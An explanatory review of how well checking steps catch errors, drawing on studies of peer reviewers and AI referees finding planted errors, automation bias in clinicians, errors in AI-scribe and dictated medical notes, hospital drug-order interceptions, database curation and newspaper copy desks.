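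Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* pooled ten randomised trials of training, up to April 2022. Its evidence on error detection comes from a single trial of 418 reviewers, in which trained reviewers found on average 3.25 of nine errors and untrained ones found 2.7. Emails reminding reviewers to check items on a reporting checklist probably made little or no difference to how completely authors reported their work. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, an earlier analysis, covers trials in which editors sent reviewers a rating of their work or paired new reviewers with senior ones. These kinds of training had no clear effect on the quality of reviewers' reports, though results varied a lot between trials.

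Longer training may help reviewers more than a one-day workshop, which can remind them to check the randomisation but cannot teach much statistics. Schroter and colleagues cite observational research in which reviewers with extended training in epidemiology and statistics wrote better reviews. People who choose such training may differ in other ways, but the finding is consistent with the idea that reviewers need enough knowledge to recognise an error.

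### Language models as referees

Reviewers in the BMJ trial spent just under two hours on each paper. A language model can review a paper in minutes for well under a dollar, so researchers can test many more combinations of papers, errors and reviewers than the BMJ could.

For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to nine configurations of general-purpose models and two commercial review services. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found 71 errors at about 30 cents a paper. The worst, a service called Reviewer3, found 30. Together the eleven systems found 93. Adding different systems turned up new errors, but running one model three times did not.

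Pooling therefore helped a great deal, but much less than independence would predict. Multiplying the eleven miss rates gives a 0.015% chance that an error goes undetected, so none of a hundred errors should have been missed by every system. Seven were, and all seven were omissions, where Litvak had deleted something from the paper instead of altering it. In one case the missing text included the authors' statement that they had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without it, a reader should wonder whether they ran many analyses and published only the ones that worked. No system flagged the deletion. An omission is harder to notice than a false number because the remaining text still reads well and contains no contradiction.

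To test AI reviewers, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, all too recent for the models to have seen in training. The errors were in citations, numerical results, mathematics and general matters such as consistency. They ranged from subtle, such as a flipped sign on a minor term, to blatant, such as percentages that add up to more than 100.

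How many errors a model found depended heavily on its instructions. With a one-sentence request for a referee's report, GPT-5.5 found 61% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 found 37% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. Long instructions on what to check raised Claude's rate to 53% and Gemini's to 37%. They barely improved GPT-5.5's rate on the astrophysics papers but raised it from 64% to 81% on the machine learning papers.

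The researchers also tested Claude Code, an agent that uses the same Claude model but can run programs and fetch papers from the internet. Given the one-sentence request, it read the paper, ran no calculations, and found 29% of the astrophysics errors. Given the long instructions, it wrote and ran 21 scripts in total and found 61%, but it never fetched a cited paper to check whether the citation was accurate. Skepthical, a system that Zubeldia and colleagues built, is programmed to fetch the cited papers.

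| System, on astrophysics papers | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude, long instructions | 21% | 79% | 55% | 58% | 53% |
| Claude Code, long instructions | 27% | 91% | 71% | 56% | 61% |
| Skepthical | 47% | 80% | 74% | 82% | 71% |

Every system was weakest on citations, as is human review, and referees have also missed invented references. Compulsory retrieval made a large difference in astrophysics but none in machine learning, probably because the models already knew the machine learning literature well. In that field, Skepthical found 53% of the citation errors and Claude Code found 60%. Skepthical also uses models from three companies, so compulsory retrieval and other checks may not explain all of its lead in astrophysics. With a shorter version of the long instructions, GPT-5.5 alone reached 69% in astrophysics,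 which was not statistically different from Skepthical's result.

Someone who is free to take a step thus may not take it. Claude Code had time to check the sources, unlike the hurried copy editors at the Globe and Mail, but still did not look at them.

Weaker models can be almost useless. In the same benchmark, two small models trained to review papers found fewer than 3% of the errors. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, gave two older models 55 machine-learning papers containing 145 errors. The models found 12.1% of the errors, or 22.2% when instructed to check numbers and figures against each other. Supplying the figures made detection worse. When the models received only the text, half of their reviews still described figures. Both models gave average scores of 7 or more out of 10 to papers that human reviewers had scored at 3.4, so an editor could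 not have used the scores to decide which papers needed a closer look.

### False alarms and rare errors

Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers and found 71 planted errors, but nobody knows how many of its other comments were right. In the BMJ trials, Schroter and colleagues likewise counted the errors that referees found but not the referees' mistaken objections.

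Zubeldia and colleagues gave the systems copies of the papers without planted errors, and had a panel of mostly other language models judge the objections. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the objections were clearly false. Skepthical's rate was 2.8% in astrophysics and 4.0% in machine learning. Objections to the mathematics were false much more often, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning across the stronger systems. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a checker that found 60% of 90 planted mistakes in AI papers. Human researchers reviewed 316 of its objections to other published papers and confirmed 263 (83%), a rate high enough that authors can reasonably be expected to read such a list.

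Newer models do better still on narrower tasks. In *MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of calculations in medical physics, five recent models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 caught at least 96.7% of planted errors and wrongly flagged at most 4% of correct calculations. However, most of the planted errors were large, and half the calculations in one part of the test were wrong, presumably a much higher share than in a working hospital.

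If 100 of 10,000 calculations are wrong, a checker that performs exactly at those limits catches 97 of them and also flags 396 correct ones, so only about one alarm in five is real. *MedPhysBench* reports that for seven weaker models, no more than one alarm in eleven is real. A physicist who gets four false alarms for every real one may still find the checker worthwhile if each alarm takes a minute to resolve. If each takes an hour, the physicist will probably start to ignore them, and the interception rate will fall well below the detection rate.

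### Whether people and models find different errors

A model that finds 71% of the errors in psychology papers is not necessarily better than a referee who finds 29% of the errors in a medical trial. The papers and errors were different, and the model did not stop after finding three fatal flaws, whereas a referee might have. For a journal that already has referees, whether a model finds errors they miss matters more than how the two detection rates compare.

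In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) studied real reviews instead of planted errors. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers in Nature and related journals. The criticisms came from human reviewers and three AI reviewers. About 26% of the AI reviewers' points were ones no human reviewer had made. GPT-5.2 scored 60% on a combined measure of whether criticisms were correct, important and well supported, against 48% for the best human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviews averaged almost nine, so the human reviewers may have scored lower because they included minor points.

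Overlap was 21% between AI reviewers and 3% between human reviewers. Editors often choose referees for their different expertise, which may explain part of the gap. A common complaint about peer review is that referees disagree. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that a standard measure of their agreement averaged only 0.34 across 48 studies, where 1 would be perfect. Some of that disagreement is noise, but the low overlap between human reviewers suggests that some may come from referees noticing different things, which the theory of independent readers requires.

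Models show less of this variety. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine model judges from seven families that was equivalent to about two independent votes after adjusting for shared errors. An employer who replaces three people with three models may therefore lose more error detection than a comparison of individual detection rates would suggest.

Human and AI reviewers seem to differ in consistent ways. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), they commented on the same paragraph about seven times per paper. The human reviewers raised another nine concerns per paper that no AI system did, typically about scope, novelty or motivation, while the AI systems listed many more technical faults. One human reviewer and one model therefore look like a better pair than two of either. However, these figures only compare the criticisms that reviewers made, so they leave out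 any error that everyone missed. Measuring a joint detection rate would require giving human and AI reviewers the same papers with planted errors.

### People who check a machine's answers

Often a person makes the final decision on whether to accept a machine's output. Researchers can plant errors here too, by deliberately showing people wrong machine advice. Psychologists divide automation bias into commission errors, such as following that advice, and omission errors, in which people miss problems the machine did not flag. Experiments more often test for commission errors.

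*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust. The experimenters had deliberately made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
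| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the system's suggestions were correct, experience made almost no difference to the radiologists' accuracy, so an employer who saw only those cases would see no reason to pay for senior radiologists. When a suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to get the right answer, though they were still wrong more than half the time.

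The figures compare wrong advice with right advice, so they include the loss of useful help as well as any harm from the wrong advice. Another experiment measured the harm separately. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice from a machine reduced accuracy significantly below what people achieved without any advice.

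Other experiments have found much smaller effects. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public and cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point first made an identification themselves, then saw a recommendation that they could adopt or ignore. The public switched to a wrong recommendation at a rate of 9.0%, and the cadets at a rate of 3.9%. The task was different from reading mammograms, but the participants had also committed to an answer before they saw the machine's. This gave them something to compare it with, which Bainbridge thought the supervisor of an automated system would lack. Whether answering first protects people is worth testing directly.

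How much people care about the task also seems to matter. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited paid online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found no bias all used experts on work that resembled their own, and those of the nine that did the same found much weaker effects. Expertise does not always prevent automation bias, though, since the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment were experts doing a familiar task.

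The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, and when they had a favourable attitude to AI. In an office, people will likewise approve more wrong drafts if approving a draft takes one click and disputing it means filling in a form.

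Researchers have tried several remedies, with mixed success. Having the software explain its recommendations does not reliably help, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Another remedy is to have the software withhold its prediction in some cases and leave them to the clinician. In a randomised test with clinicians, reported in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), this reduced the harm from wrong predictions, but clinicians missed the diagnosis in more of the patients who were ill. Perhaps some clinicians took the missing prediction as a sign that the patient was well, which would be an omission error.

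Professional skill has the most consistent support. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of decisions in breast imaging, the odds of automation bias among more advanced trainees were about a tenth of those among junior ones. The study had only 20 trainees, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the direction agrees with the mammogram results. This finding also makes Gan and Gan's model look worse for employers. If people lose skill when a good checker does most of the work, they will miss more of its wrong answers while it is running, as well as doing worse without it when it breaks down.

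Supervision can still work well. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial in which general cardiologists worked with AMIE, a medical language model. The cardiologists said that 6.5% of its responses contained clinically significant fabrications. They usually identified these, and assessments made with the model's help had fewer errors overall. However, nobody had planted the fabrications, and the 6.5% includes only those the cardiologists reported.

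### What planted errors leave out

The detection rate in any of these experiments depends partly on which errors the experimenters chose to plant. Litvak's first set was so easy that the models found nearly everything, and a harder set took several attempts. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of errors in scientific papers, used language models to write the errors and a series of filters to discard unsuitable ones. In the papers from outside machine learning, only 7% of GPT-5's errors passed the filters, compared with 32% of those from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The remaining errors are those that a model could write and the filters would accept, so they may not resemble natural errors. If referees are good at finding common kinds of error and bad at finding rare ones, a test that gives every kind equal weight will underrate them.

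Reviewers also behave differently in an experiment, though it is hard to say whether they become more or less careful. The BMJ told participants in the training trial that the papers were part of a study, and did not pay them. Schroter and colleagues thought this might have made reviewers careless, or that knowing someone would assess them might have made them careful. Some reviewers searched the literature and discovered that the test papers came from published articles. A few of them assumed the papers must be good, while others realised that someone had tampered with the papers and looked harder.

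Greenhalgh went further, complaining that the BMJ treated refereeing as a technical matter of spotting errors, when she thought it was mainly a matter of interpretation and judgment. A referee who says that a sound study answers a question nobody needs to ask scores nothing, because that is not a planted error. An editor may value that remark above five corrections to the statistics, and the human reviewers in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* made many such remarks.

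Referees may also prevent errors that they never see. An author who expects an expert to read the methods section has a reason to check it first, and one who expects to be found out may not submit a careless paper. A planted-error experiment starts with a finished manuscript, so it cannot measure this effect. Peer review could also make authors less careful, if they rely on referees to catch their mistakes. Smith pointed out in 1997 that nobody had compared peer review with having none, for instance by letting editors publish what they liked and leaving readers to sort out the rest in the letters pages.

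## Error counts at each step of ordinary work

Experiments with planted errors show how people read when a researcher has set the task. To study ordinary work, researchers can save a copy of a document before and after each person handles it, and count the errors in each copy. The drop in errors at each step is its *net removal*, which equals the errors the person corrected minus any they introduced. If a typist receives a page with 20 errors, corrects 12 and makes 2 new ones, the next reader receives 10. The net removal is 10 errors, or 50%, although the typist corrected 60% of the original errors.

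Counting errors at each step requires a record of what the document should have said, which most offices don't have. Medical dictation is an exception, because the doctor's recording can serve as the standard.

### Dictated medical notes

Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, studied 217 notes that 144 doctors at two American health systems dictated in 2016. Software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist edited the text, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. To create a standard for comparison, a pharmacy or medical student replayed each recording at different speeds and typed what the doctor had said, using the patient's record to settle doubtful words. Annotators then marked every difference between this standard and the software's text, the transcriptionist's edited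 version and the signed note.

Two doctors judged which errors were clinically significant, meaning they could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's care. In one note, for example, "the patient disagreed with this recommendation" had become "the patient did agree with this recommendation".

| Version of the note | All errors | Errors per 100 words | Clinically significant errors | Notes with a clinically significant error |
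| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software's text | 8,161 | 7.4 | 468 | 64% |
| After the transcriptionist | 461 | 0.4 | 41 | 15% |
| After the doctor signed | 328 | 0.3 | 21 | 8% |

The transcriptionists' net removal was 94% for all errors and 91% for significant ones, compared with 29% and 49% for the doctors. The transcriptionists had already removed the easy errors, so these rates don't show that the doctors were much worse readers. The software's text contained 574 nonsensical substitutions, such as "neck veins are evaluated" for "follow up in 3 to 5 days", and only 31 were left when the doctors saw the notes.

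The doctors did better on the errors that mattered more, but their results varied by the type of content. Medication errors fell from 15 to 6 at this step and errors in diagnoses from 21 to 18, while the total for physical examinations, laboratory tests and imaging stayed at 21. Doctors may look hardest at the parts of a note that give instructions, though the numbers are small. They still missed some medication errors. One doctor dictated that a patient should take the painkiller oxycodone every four hours as needed. The software left out "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put it back.

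Doctors removed 59% of the remaining errors from office notes (128 fell to 53), but only 16% from discharge summaries and 19% from reports of operations. (The paper also gives 239 as the number of errors in office notes after transcription, but only 128 fits the overall total.) Doctors removed about half of the clinically significant errors from each type of note, so the extra corrections to office notes were mostly minor.

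Some doctors evidently signed notes without reading them. When transcriptionists can't make out a word, they leave a conspicuous mark for the doctor to replace. Zhou and colleagues found these marks in 16 signed notes, or 7%, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. Doctors took about a day or more to sign half of the notes, and 146 days to sign one, by which time the doctor had probably forgotten the missing word.

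The true error totals are probably higher than these counts at every stage. In 33 notes that two annotators both marked, each missed about 22% of the errors the other found, although most of the disagreements concerned minor changes to ordinary English. Errors that a transcriptionist misses tend to be subtler, so annotators may have missed more of them, in which case 94% is somewhat too high.

A larger gap is that only departures from what the doctor said count as errors here. If a doctor dictated the wrong dose and the transcriptionist queried it, that catch would not count as an error removed. The 94% therefore measures the check transcriptionists were meant to perform, and their incidental catches would be additional.

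### What the doctor would have faced alone

If the hospitals had dropped the transcriptionists and the doctors had still removed 29% of the errors in the software's text, about 5,800 errors would have remained, or 5.3 per 100 words instead of 0.3. At the doctors' rate for significant errors, about 240 of those would have remained instead of 21. To match the two steps combined, a doctor working alone would have had to remove 96% of all errors.

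The 29% is a doubtful guide, however, because it comes from a different task. The doctors reviewed notes with about two errors each, all of which a professional had already missed. The software's text had 38 errors per note, many of them obvious, and a doctor would surely have fixed a larger share of them. Doctors who knew that nobody else had read the text might also have paid more attention, or spoken more clearly in the first place.

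Other effects could work in the opposite direction. Fixing 38 errors takes time, which doctors already lack, and someone busy repairing grammar may overlook a wrong drug. Zhou and colleagues warned that moving all the editing to doctors could increase errors if they could not review their notes adequately. Error counts from a three-step process cannot show how people would behave in a two-step one.

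The net number of errors removed also doesn't show how many a step added. The transcriptionists introduced some errors, such as typing "hom" for "him". They might have removed 7,710 errors and added 10, or removed 8,000 and added 300, and 461 would have remained either way. An employer deciding whether to keep the step may need only the net figure, but one who wants to improve it has to track each error, because some errors call for more careful typing and others for more careful listening.

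### Errors in notes that AI scribes write

The 2016 software was designed to transcribe doctors' dictation word for word. Many hospitals now use AI scribes, which record the conversation between doctor and patient and draft the whole note. The doctor is normally the only person who checks the draft. Because a scribe also selects what goes in the note, its errors are often fluent sentences or missing facts, which are harder to spot than a transcription error like "neck veins are evaluated".

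*Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025) reports a test of two commercial scribes. Medical residents and researchers read aloud from scripts based on 11 real consultations, and the residents then found 127 errors in the 44 resulting drafts, including 88 omissions. Biro suggests that omissions may be the hardest errors for a doctor to notice, because the doctor has to remember what the patient said, perhaps after seeing several other patients. A false statement is at least visible in the draft. The AI referees that missed Litvak's deleted passages had a similar weakness.

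Doctors at the University of California, Davis, assessed AI-drafted notes on their own visits, usually on the same day. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of 356 drafts had omissions and 11.5% had invented content. About 5% contained an error that could have caused serious harm if uncorrected, such as an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain that was not part of the doctor's plan.

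The largest of these audits, *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and had an AI model list possible errors in the 565 resulting notes. That model and one from another company then reviewed the list, with instructions to reject every item they defensibly could. At least one error survived this review in 31% of the notes. Two of the scribes wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations. In one of these consultations, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, yet the note had an examination section describing the rash.

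| Audit | Drafts | Who judged the errors | Drafts with at least one error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biro | 44 | Residents who had played the doctor | 70% |
| Taylor and colleagues | 356 | Doctors who had seen the patient | 32% |
| Fox and colleagues | 565 | AI models with strict instructions | 31% |

These percentages are a poor guide to which scribes are better, because they depend heavily on the reviewer's standard. When Fox and colleagues had a model review a sample of the possible errors again, changing only the instruction from strict to lenient, the share it upheld rose from 9% to 79%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error. A physician among the researchers checked nine important items that the strict reviewers had rejected and found that all nine were real failures, so the strict count is probably too low.

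For the same reason, comparing these figures with the 64% of software-written notes that had a significant error in 2016 does not show that drafts have become twice as good. Percentages for net removal are more reliable than error counts if the same annotators apply one standard to every version. A stricter standard then raises the counts both before and after the step, so much of its effect cancels out.

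Doctors' notes are imperfect too. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians revised accounts of 100 hospital stays to meet a quality standard. They changed 31.5% of the text in the AI's accounts and 44.8% in those written by doctors. But UW Medicine, the University of Washington's health system, describes a comparison in which 30 raters scored human notes higher than AI scribes' notes in every case, without knowing which were which. The tasks differed, since a hospital course summarises existing records, whereas a scribe works from a conversation.

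An AI scribe can also pass on someone else's error. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two products on simulated visits in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes. One product carried 11 of them into its notes and the other carried 12. Both left out the rest, so they worked as a weak incidental check. They carried over 8 and 10 of the 10 distortions of what the patient had said, but only 3 and 2 of the 10 distortions of what the clinician had said. The clinician presumably spoke the language of the note, which would have let the scribes use the clinician's own words as well as the interpreter's version.

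### How doctors review the drafts

An audit of drafts can count the errors that reach the doctor, but it doesn't measure how many the doctor catches. Hospitals can easily record how much of each draft changes before signing, but that doesn't reliably measure checking either. In the vendor's figures for 960 notes at Davis, doctors typically changed 9% of the words and left 15% of the notes exactly as the scribe wrote them. One doctor changed 2% of the words on average and another changed 69%. Some untouched notes may have needed no changes, since the doctors had no complaint about two-thirds of the drafts they assessed, but Taylor and colleagues did not report whether the untouched notes were accurate.

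*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts with final text for 200 notes at another Californian medical centre. Of 713 edited passages, 40% involved tests, procedures or orders, 30% symptoms and 27% medication. Far fewer involved tone or terminology, so the doctors were clearly reading for substance. In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians with more complex cases and more legal or billing scrutiny reported spending more effort on corrections. Clinicians often either edited extensively or used the scribe only for sections they considered reliable.

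Still, some edits to clinical facts add new information rather than correct an error. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, analysed 30,000 visits documented with a commercial scribe. They estimate that in more than 45% of the edited notes, the doctor added something the scribe could not have known from its inputs. A doctor might add a laboratory result that arrived later, which improves the note without showing that the draft was wrong. The annotators of the dictated notes could tell such additions from corrections because they had the recordings. Doctors had added information to 27% of those notes and deleted some from 17%.

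Edits may not improve a note. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes simulated consultations in which an AI system interviewed the patient and a doctor had to approve its conclusions. The doctors often edited its notes, mostly to shorten them. An independent panel compared the edited and unedited versions and found no statistically significant improvement in the diagnoses or treatment plans.

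*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* comes closer to measuring error detection, because six doctors worked from the same AI drafts. An audit of 50 drafts found six omissions and one invented treatment, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five doctors deleted the invented treatment, and the least experienced left it in. This result is consistent with the mammogram experiment, in which experience helped most when the machine was wrong, but it rests on a single error. The omissions may have been unimportant, since the doctors left out the same items 58% of the time when they wrote the notes by hand.

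Clinicians can also reject a draft outright. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an AI checker to count errors in 1,570 drafted replies to patients. The 132 drafts that clinicians used had 36 errors, compared with about 86 expected in 132 drafts picked at random. Choosing which drafts to use therefore seems to have kept out more than half of the errors, unless clinicians used drafts for the easier messages. Some types of error, including failures to tell the patient to seek urgent care, were slightly more common in the drafts they used. Here too, the reviewers seem to have been weakest at noticing what was missing.

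### Drug orders in two hospitals

Several people handle a drug order before the patient receives the drug. Leape, Bates and colleagues (1995), in *Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events*, traced errors through these steps in 11 units of two Boston hospitals during six months of 1993. Nurse investigators visited each unit at least once a day, asked the staff about mistakes and read the patients' records, as they had no standard copy to compare the orders with. Colleagues of the people involved then interviewed them about what had happened. The investigators counted only errors that had injured a patient or could have done so.

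| Stage where the error arose | Errors | Errors intercepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor orders the drug | 130 | 63 (48%) |
| Staff copy and verify the order | 40 | 13 (33%) |
| Pharmacy dispenses the drug | 38 | 13 (34%) |
| Nurse gives the drug | 126 | 2 (2%) |
| All stages | 334 | 91 (27%) |

Errors were much more likely to reach the patient when no one else handled the drug afterwards. Doctors ordered 50 wrong doses, and other staff intercepted 35 of them. Of the 34 wrong doses that arose when a nurse gave the drug, only two were intercepted. Both groups made the same kind of mistake, but the doctors' orders went through a pharmacist and a nurse before reaching the patient.

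Nurses made 86% of the interceptions and pharmacists made 12%. Nurses had more than one opportunity to see an order, and they had better information, so these figures don't show that they were better at reading orders. Pharmacists sometimes lacked the laboratory results or clinical details that would have shown an order to be wrong, while nurses had the patient in front of them. The nurses' check was partly planned, because the hospitals required them to look for allergies before giving a drug. But it probably worked well in large part because their main job put a trained person next to the patient with the drug in hand.

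That leaves about two interceptions for everyone else, including the unit secretaries who copied doctors' handwritten orders onto medication sheets. The secretaries had no medical training, and they seem to have caught almost nothing even though they handled every word. The copying stage also produced 40 errors. One of the hospitals had recently introduced computerised ordering, which makes the copying unnecessary.

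Leape and colleagues point out that some catches would have left no record, such as when a nurse noticed a mistake in a telephone order and the doctor changed it before the nurse wrote it down. The same might have been true when a secretary asked a doctor about an illegible dose. The true interception rate may therefore be well above 27%.

Double counting probably makes 27% too low as well. If a doctor ordered an overdose, the pharmacy dispensed it and a nurse gave it, the investigators recorded three errors, because each of them could have prevented it. They counted 334 errors in 264 events. An order that someone stopped early could be counted at fewer steps, so staff probably intercepted a larger share of events than of errors.

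Allergy errors got past repeated checks at one of the hospitals, where as many as six people could record a patient's allergies and the rules required a check at every stage. Some order sheets listed an allergy with an order for the same drug immediately below it, and about a third of the orders that conflicted with an allergy got through the rest of the system. Every check depended on somebody having copied the allergy onto the right form. Many nurses and pharmacists also did not know what to do if a doctor dismissed their objection, or thought the official procedure was useless.

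### Records in a scientific database

The Immune Epitope Database is a public collection of findings about the molecular features that immune systems recognise. Its curators, specialists with eight weeks of training, read scientific papers and enter the results in a standard form. As a planned check, a colleague then compares each record with the paper and sends back comments until the two agree.

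Salimi, Edwards and colleagues (2020), in *A behind‐the‐scenes tour of the IEDB curation process*, examined what the reviewers had found in curators' records of 97 papers. The reviewers had raised 192 issues, spread across 72 of the papers (74%). Of these issues, 102 were errors in what the curator had entered and 74 were data that the curator had missed, such as the patients' ages or the number of people tested. Only 16 were typing mistakes or duplicate entries, which a spelling checker and automatic validation could prevent. Catching the other 92% required comparing the record with the paper. In 2020 a person had to do that, although language models could presumably do some of this work now.

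Nobody checked the reviewers against an outside standard, so the share of errors they caught is unknown. If their objections were justified, the curators got at least two things wrong per paper. The figure still shows that trained specialists leave plenty for a second reader to find, even when they know their work will be reviewed. Expecting a review may also have made them less careful, but we can't tell from the count.

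Reviewing and revising records took 16% of the curation effort, compared with 27% for entering the data. Since some curators made fewer errors than others and records for simple papers were often nearly perfect, the team considered replacing some reviews with spot checks. They decided that this would be cumbersome, save no effort overall and lower data quality. They kept the full review and proposed software that would record which fields reviewers changed, so that future decisions about the step could use a running count of corrections.

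## Comparisons before and after a step was changed

The database team kept its review step, so nobody knows what would have happened without it. Other organisations have cut a step, moved it or changed who does it, and a few researchers have compared errors before and after. Such a comparison reflects everything the step did, including catches that nobody recorded, but it also reflects everything else that changed at the time. When employers change a step, they usually also bring in new software or ask for more work, either of which can change the number of errors.

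### Newspaper copy desks

The number of full-time copy editors at The Washington Post fell from about 75 to 43 between early 2005 and mid-2008. In July 2009 the paper's ombudsman, Andrew Alexander, wrote a column headlined "Fewer Copy Editors, More Errors". *The Copy Editing Equation* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2009) compares this with a 2007 Orlando Sentinel column in which the public editor, Manning Pynn, reported more factual errors after the paper lost many experienced editors that June.

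Both men blamed the cuts, but newspapers were changing in other ways too. Copy editors who used to work on a print edition now also had to handle breaking news, blogs and other online material. Papers were also laying off reporters and expecting the rest to write more, so their drafts may have contained more mistakes. A paper that publishes 30% more text will print 30% more errors even if its editing is as good as before. The fall from 75 to 43 also overstates the loss of editing time, because the Post rehired some copy editors on contract and gave part-timers more shifts. CJR gives no error counts for either paper, so we can't tell whether errors per story rose, or by how much.

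Justin Martin and Ralph Martins (2016) compared the number of corrections that five daily papers printed in the year before and the year after each moved its copy editing out of the newsroom. According to a summary by the American Press Institute, corrections rose at the Raleigh News & Observer and fell at the Newport News Daily Press. There was no difference at the Hartford Courant, the Winston-Salem Journal or the Toronto Star. None of the papers seems to have changed its policy on corrections during the move.

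The kinds of error hardly changed either. Across the five papers, corrections of numbers fell from 312 to 259, and corrections of times and dates rose from 151 to 178. If corrections arrive at random, a difference as large as the one for times and dates would appear about one time in seven with no change in the underlying rate.

These results don't contradict the ombudsman, because the five papers still had every story copy edited. Four moved the work to their parent company, and the Star hired an outside firm. The study therefore tests whether copy editors need to work in the newsroom, where they know local facts and can easily question a reporter. It found no consistent sign that they do, but five papers are too few to be sure.

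Printed corrections are also a poor count of errors. A newspaper prints one only if somebody notices the error, reports it and persuades an editor that it matters. People whose names are misspelled often write in, but few readers can tell that a budget figure is wrong, and hardly any paper prints a correction for bad grammar. If a paper prints 4,000 errors a year and corrects one in 20, it prints 200 corrections. If errors then rise to 5,000 but readers report fewer of them, so that the paper corrects only one in 25, it still prints 200. Even if the share of errors corrected stayed the same, a paper with 200 corrections a year would need about 40 more before anyone could be fairly sure that the rise was not due to chance.

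The American Press Institute suggests giving the same article to an in-house copy editor and an outside one and comparing their changes. If the article contained planted errors, the comparison would also show what share of them each editor caught.

### Drug orders that doctors type themselves

When doctors type drug orders into a computer, no secretary or nurse has to copy them onto another sheet. This prevents copying errors, but it also removes any chance that the person copying an order will notice a mistake by the doctor.

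*Effect of computerized physician order entry and a team intervention* (1998) compared six units of a large hospital before and after doctors began typing their orders. Serious medication errors that nobody intercepted fell by 55%, from 10.7 to 4.86 per 1,000 patient-days.

| Errors that reached patients, per 1,000 patient-days | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Injured the patient | 4.69 | 3.88 | −17% |
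| Could have injured the patient but did not | 5.99 | 0.98 | −84% |
| Total | 10.7 | 4.86 | −55% |

About 86% of the improvement was in errors that hurt nobody. The fall in injuries was small enough to be due to chance, though a real reduction can't be ruled out. Perhaps the software was better at preventing mistakes that seldom do harm.

Errors fell at every stage, including those after the doctor's order. Clearer orders may have helped pharmacists and nurses, but a general improvement in the hospital would have produced the same pattern, and there was no comparison group because every unit had the software. The researchers randomly assigned half of the units to an additional programme that included a new role for pharmacists, but it brought no further benefit.

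A Paris ward shows more clearly which errors typing prevents, because nurses there had worked directly from the doctors' handwritten charts and nobody had been copying orders. *An Observational Study of the Impact of a Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Hernandez, Majoul and colleagues, 2015) found that 30.1% of prescribed drugs had a prescribing error before doctors began typing orders and 2.4% afterwards. Of the 479 errors in the first period, 433 were unclear orders or orders without a dose or route. The software required doctors to fill in those fields, and all three kinds of error disappeared.

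Wrong doses fell from 39 to 8, but the software may not explain the whole drop, because the hospital also had a pharmacist start checking every order at that time. Duplicate prescriptions, however, rose from 7 to 25, although the software had an alert for them, and drugs given at the wrong time rose from 8 to 28. These small numbers are uncertain because the observers watched for only two days in each period.

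*Role of computerized physician order entry systems in facilitating medication errors* (2005) also covers double dosing, and lists 22 ways in which one hospital's system made mistakes more likely. The researchers surveyed 261 junior doctors, interviewed staff and watched people use the system. The system spread a patient's drugs across several screens, so doctors could not easily see them together. Doctors also mistook lists of the pharmacy's stock for guidelines on doses. American Medical News (2005) identifies the hospital as the University of Pennsylvania's and reports that the researchers attributed 10 of the 22 problems to the technology itself and its poor links with other departments' systems.

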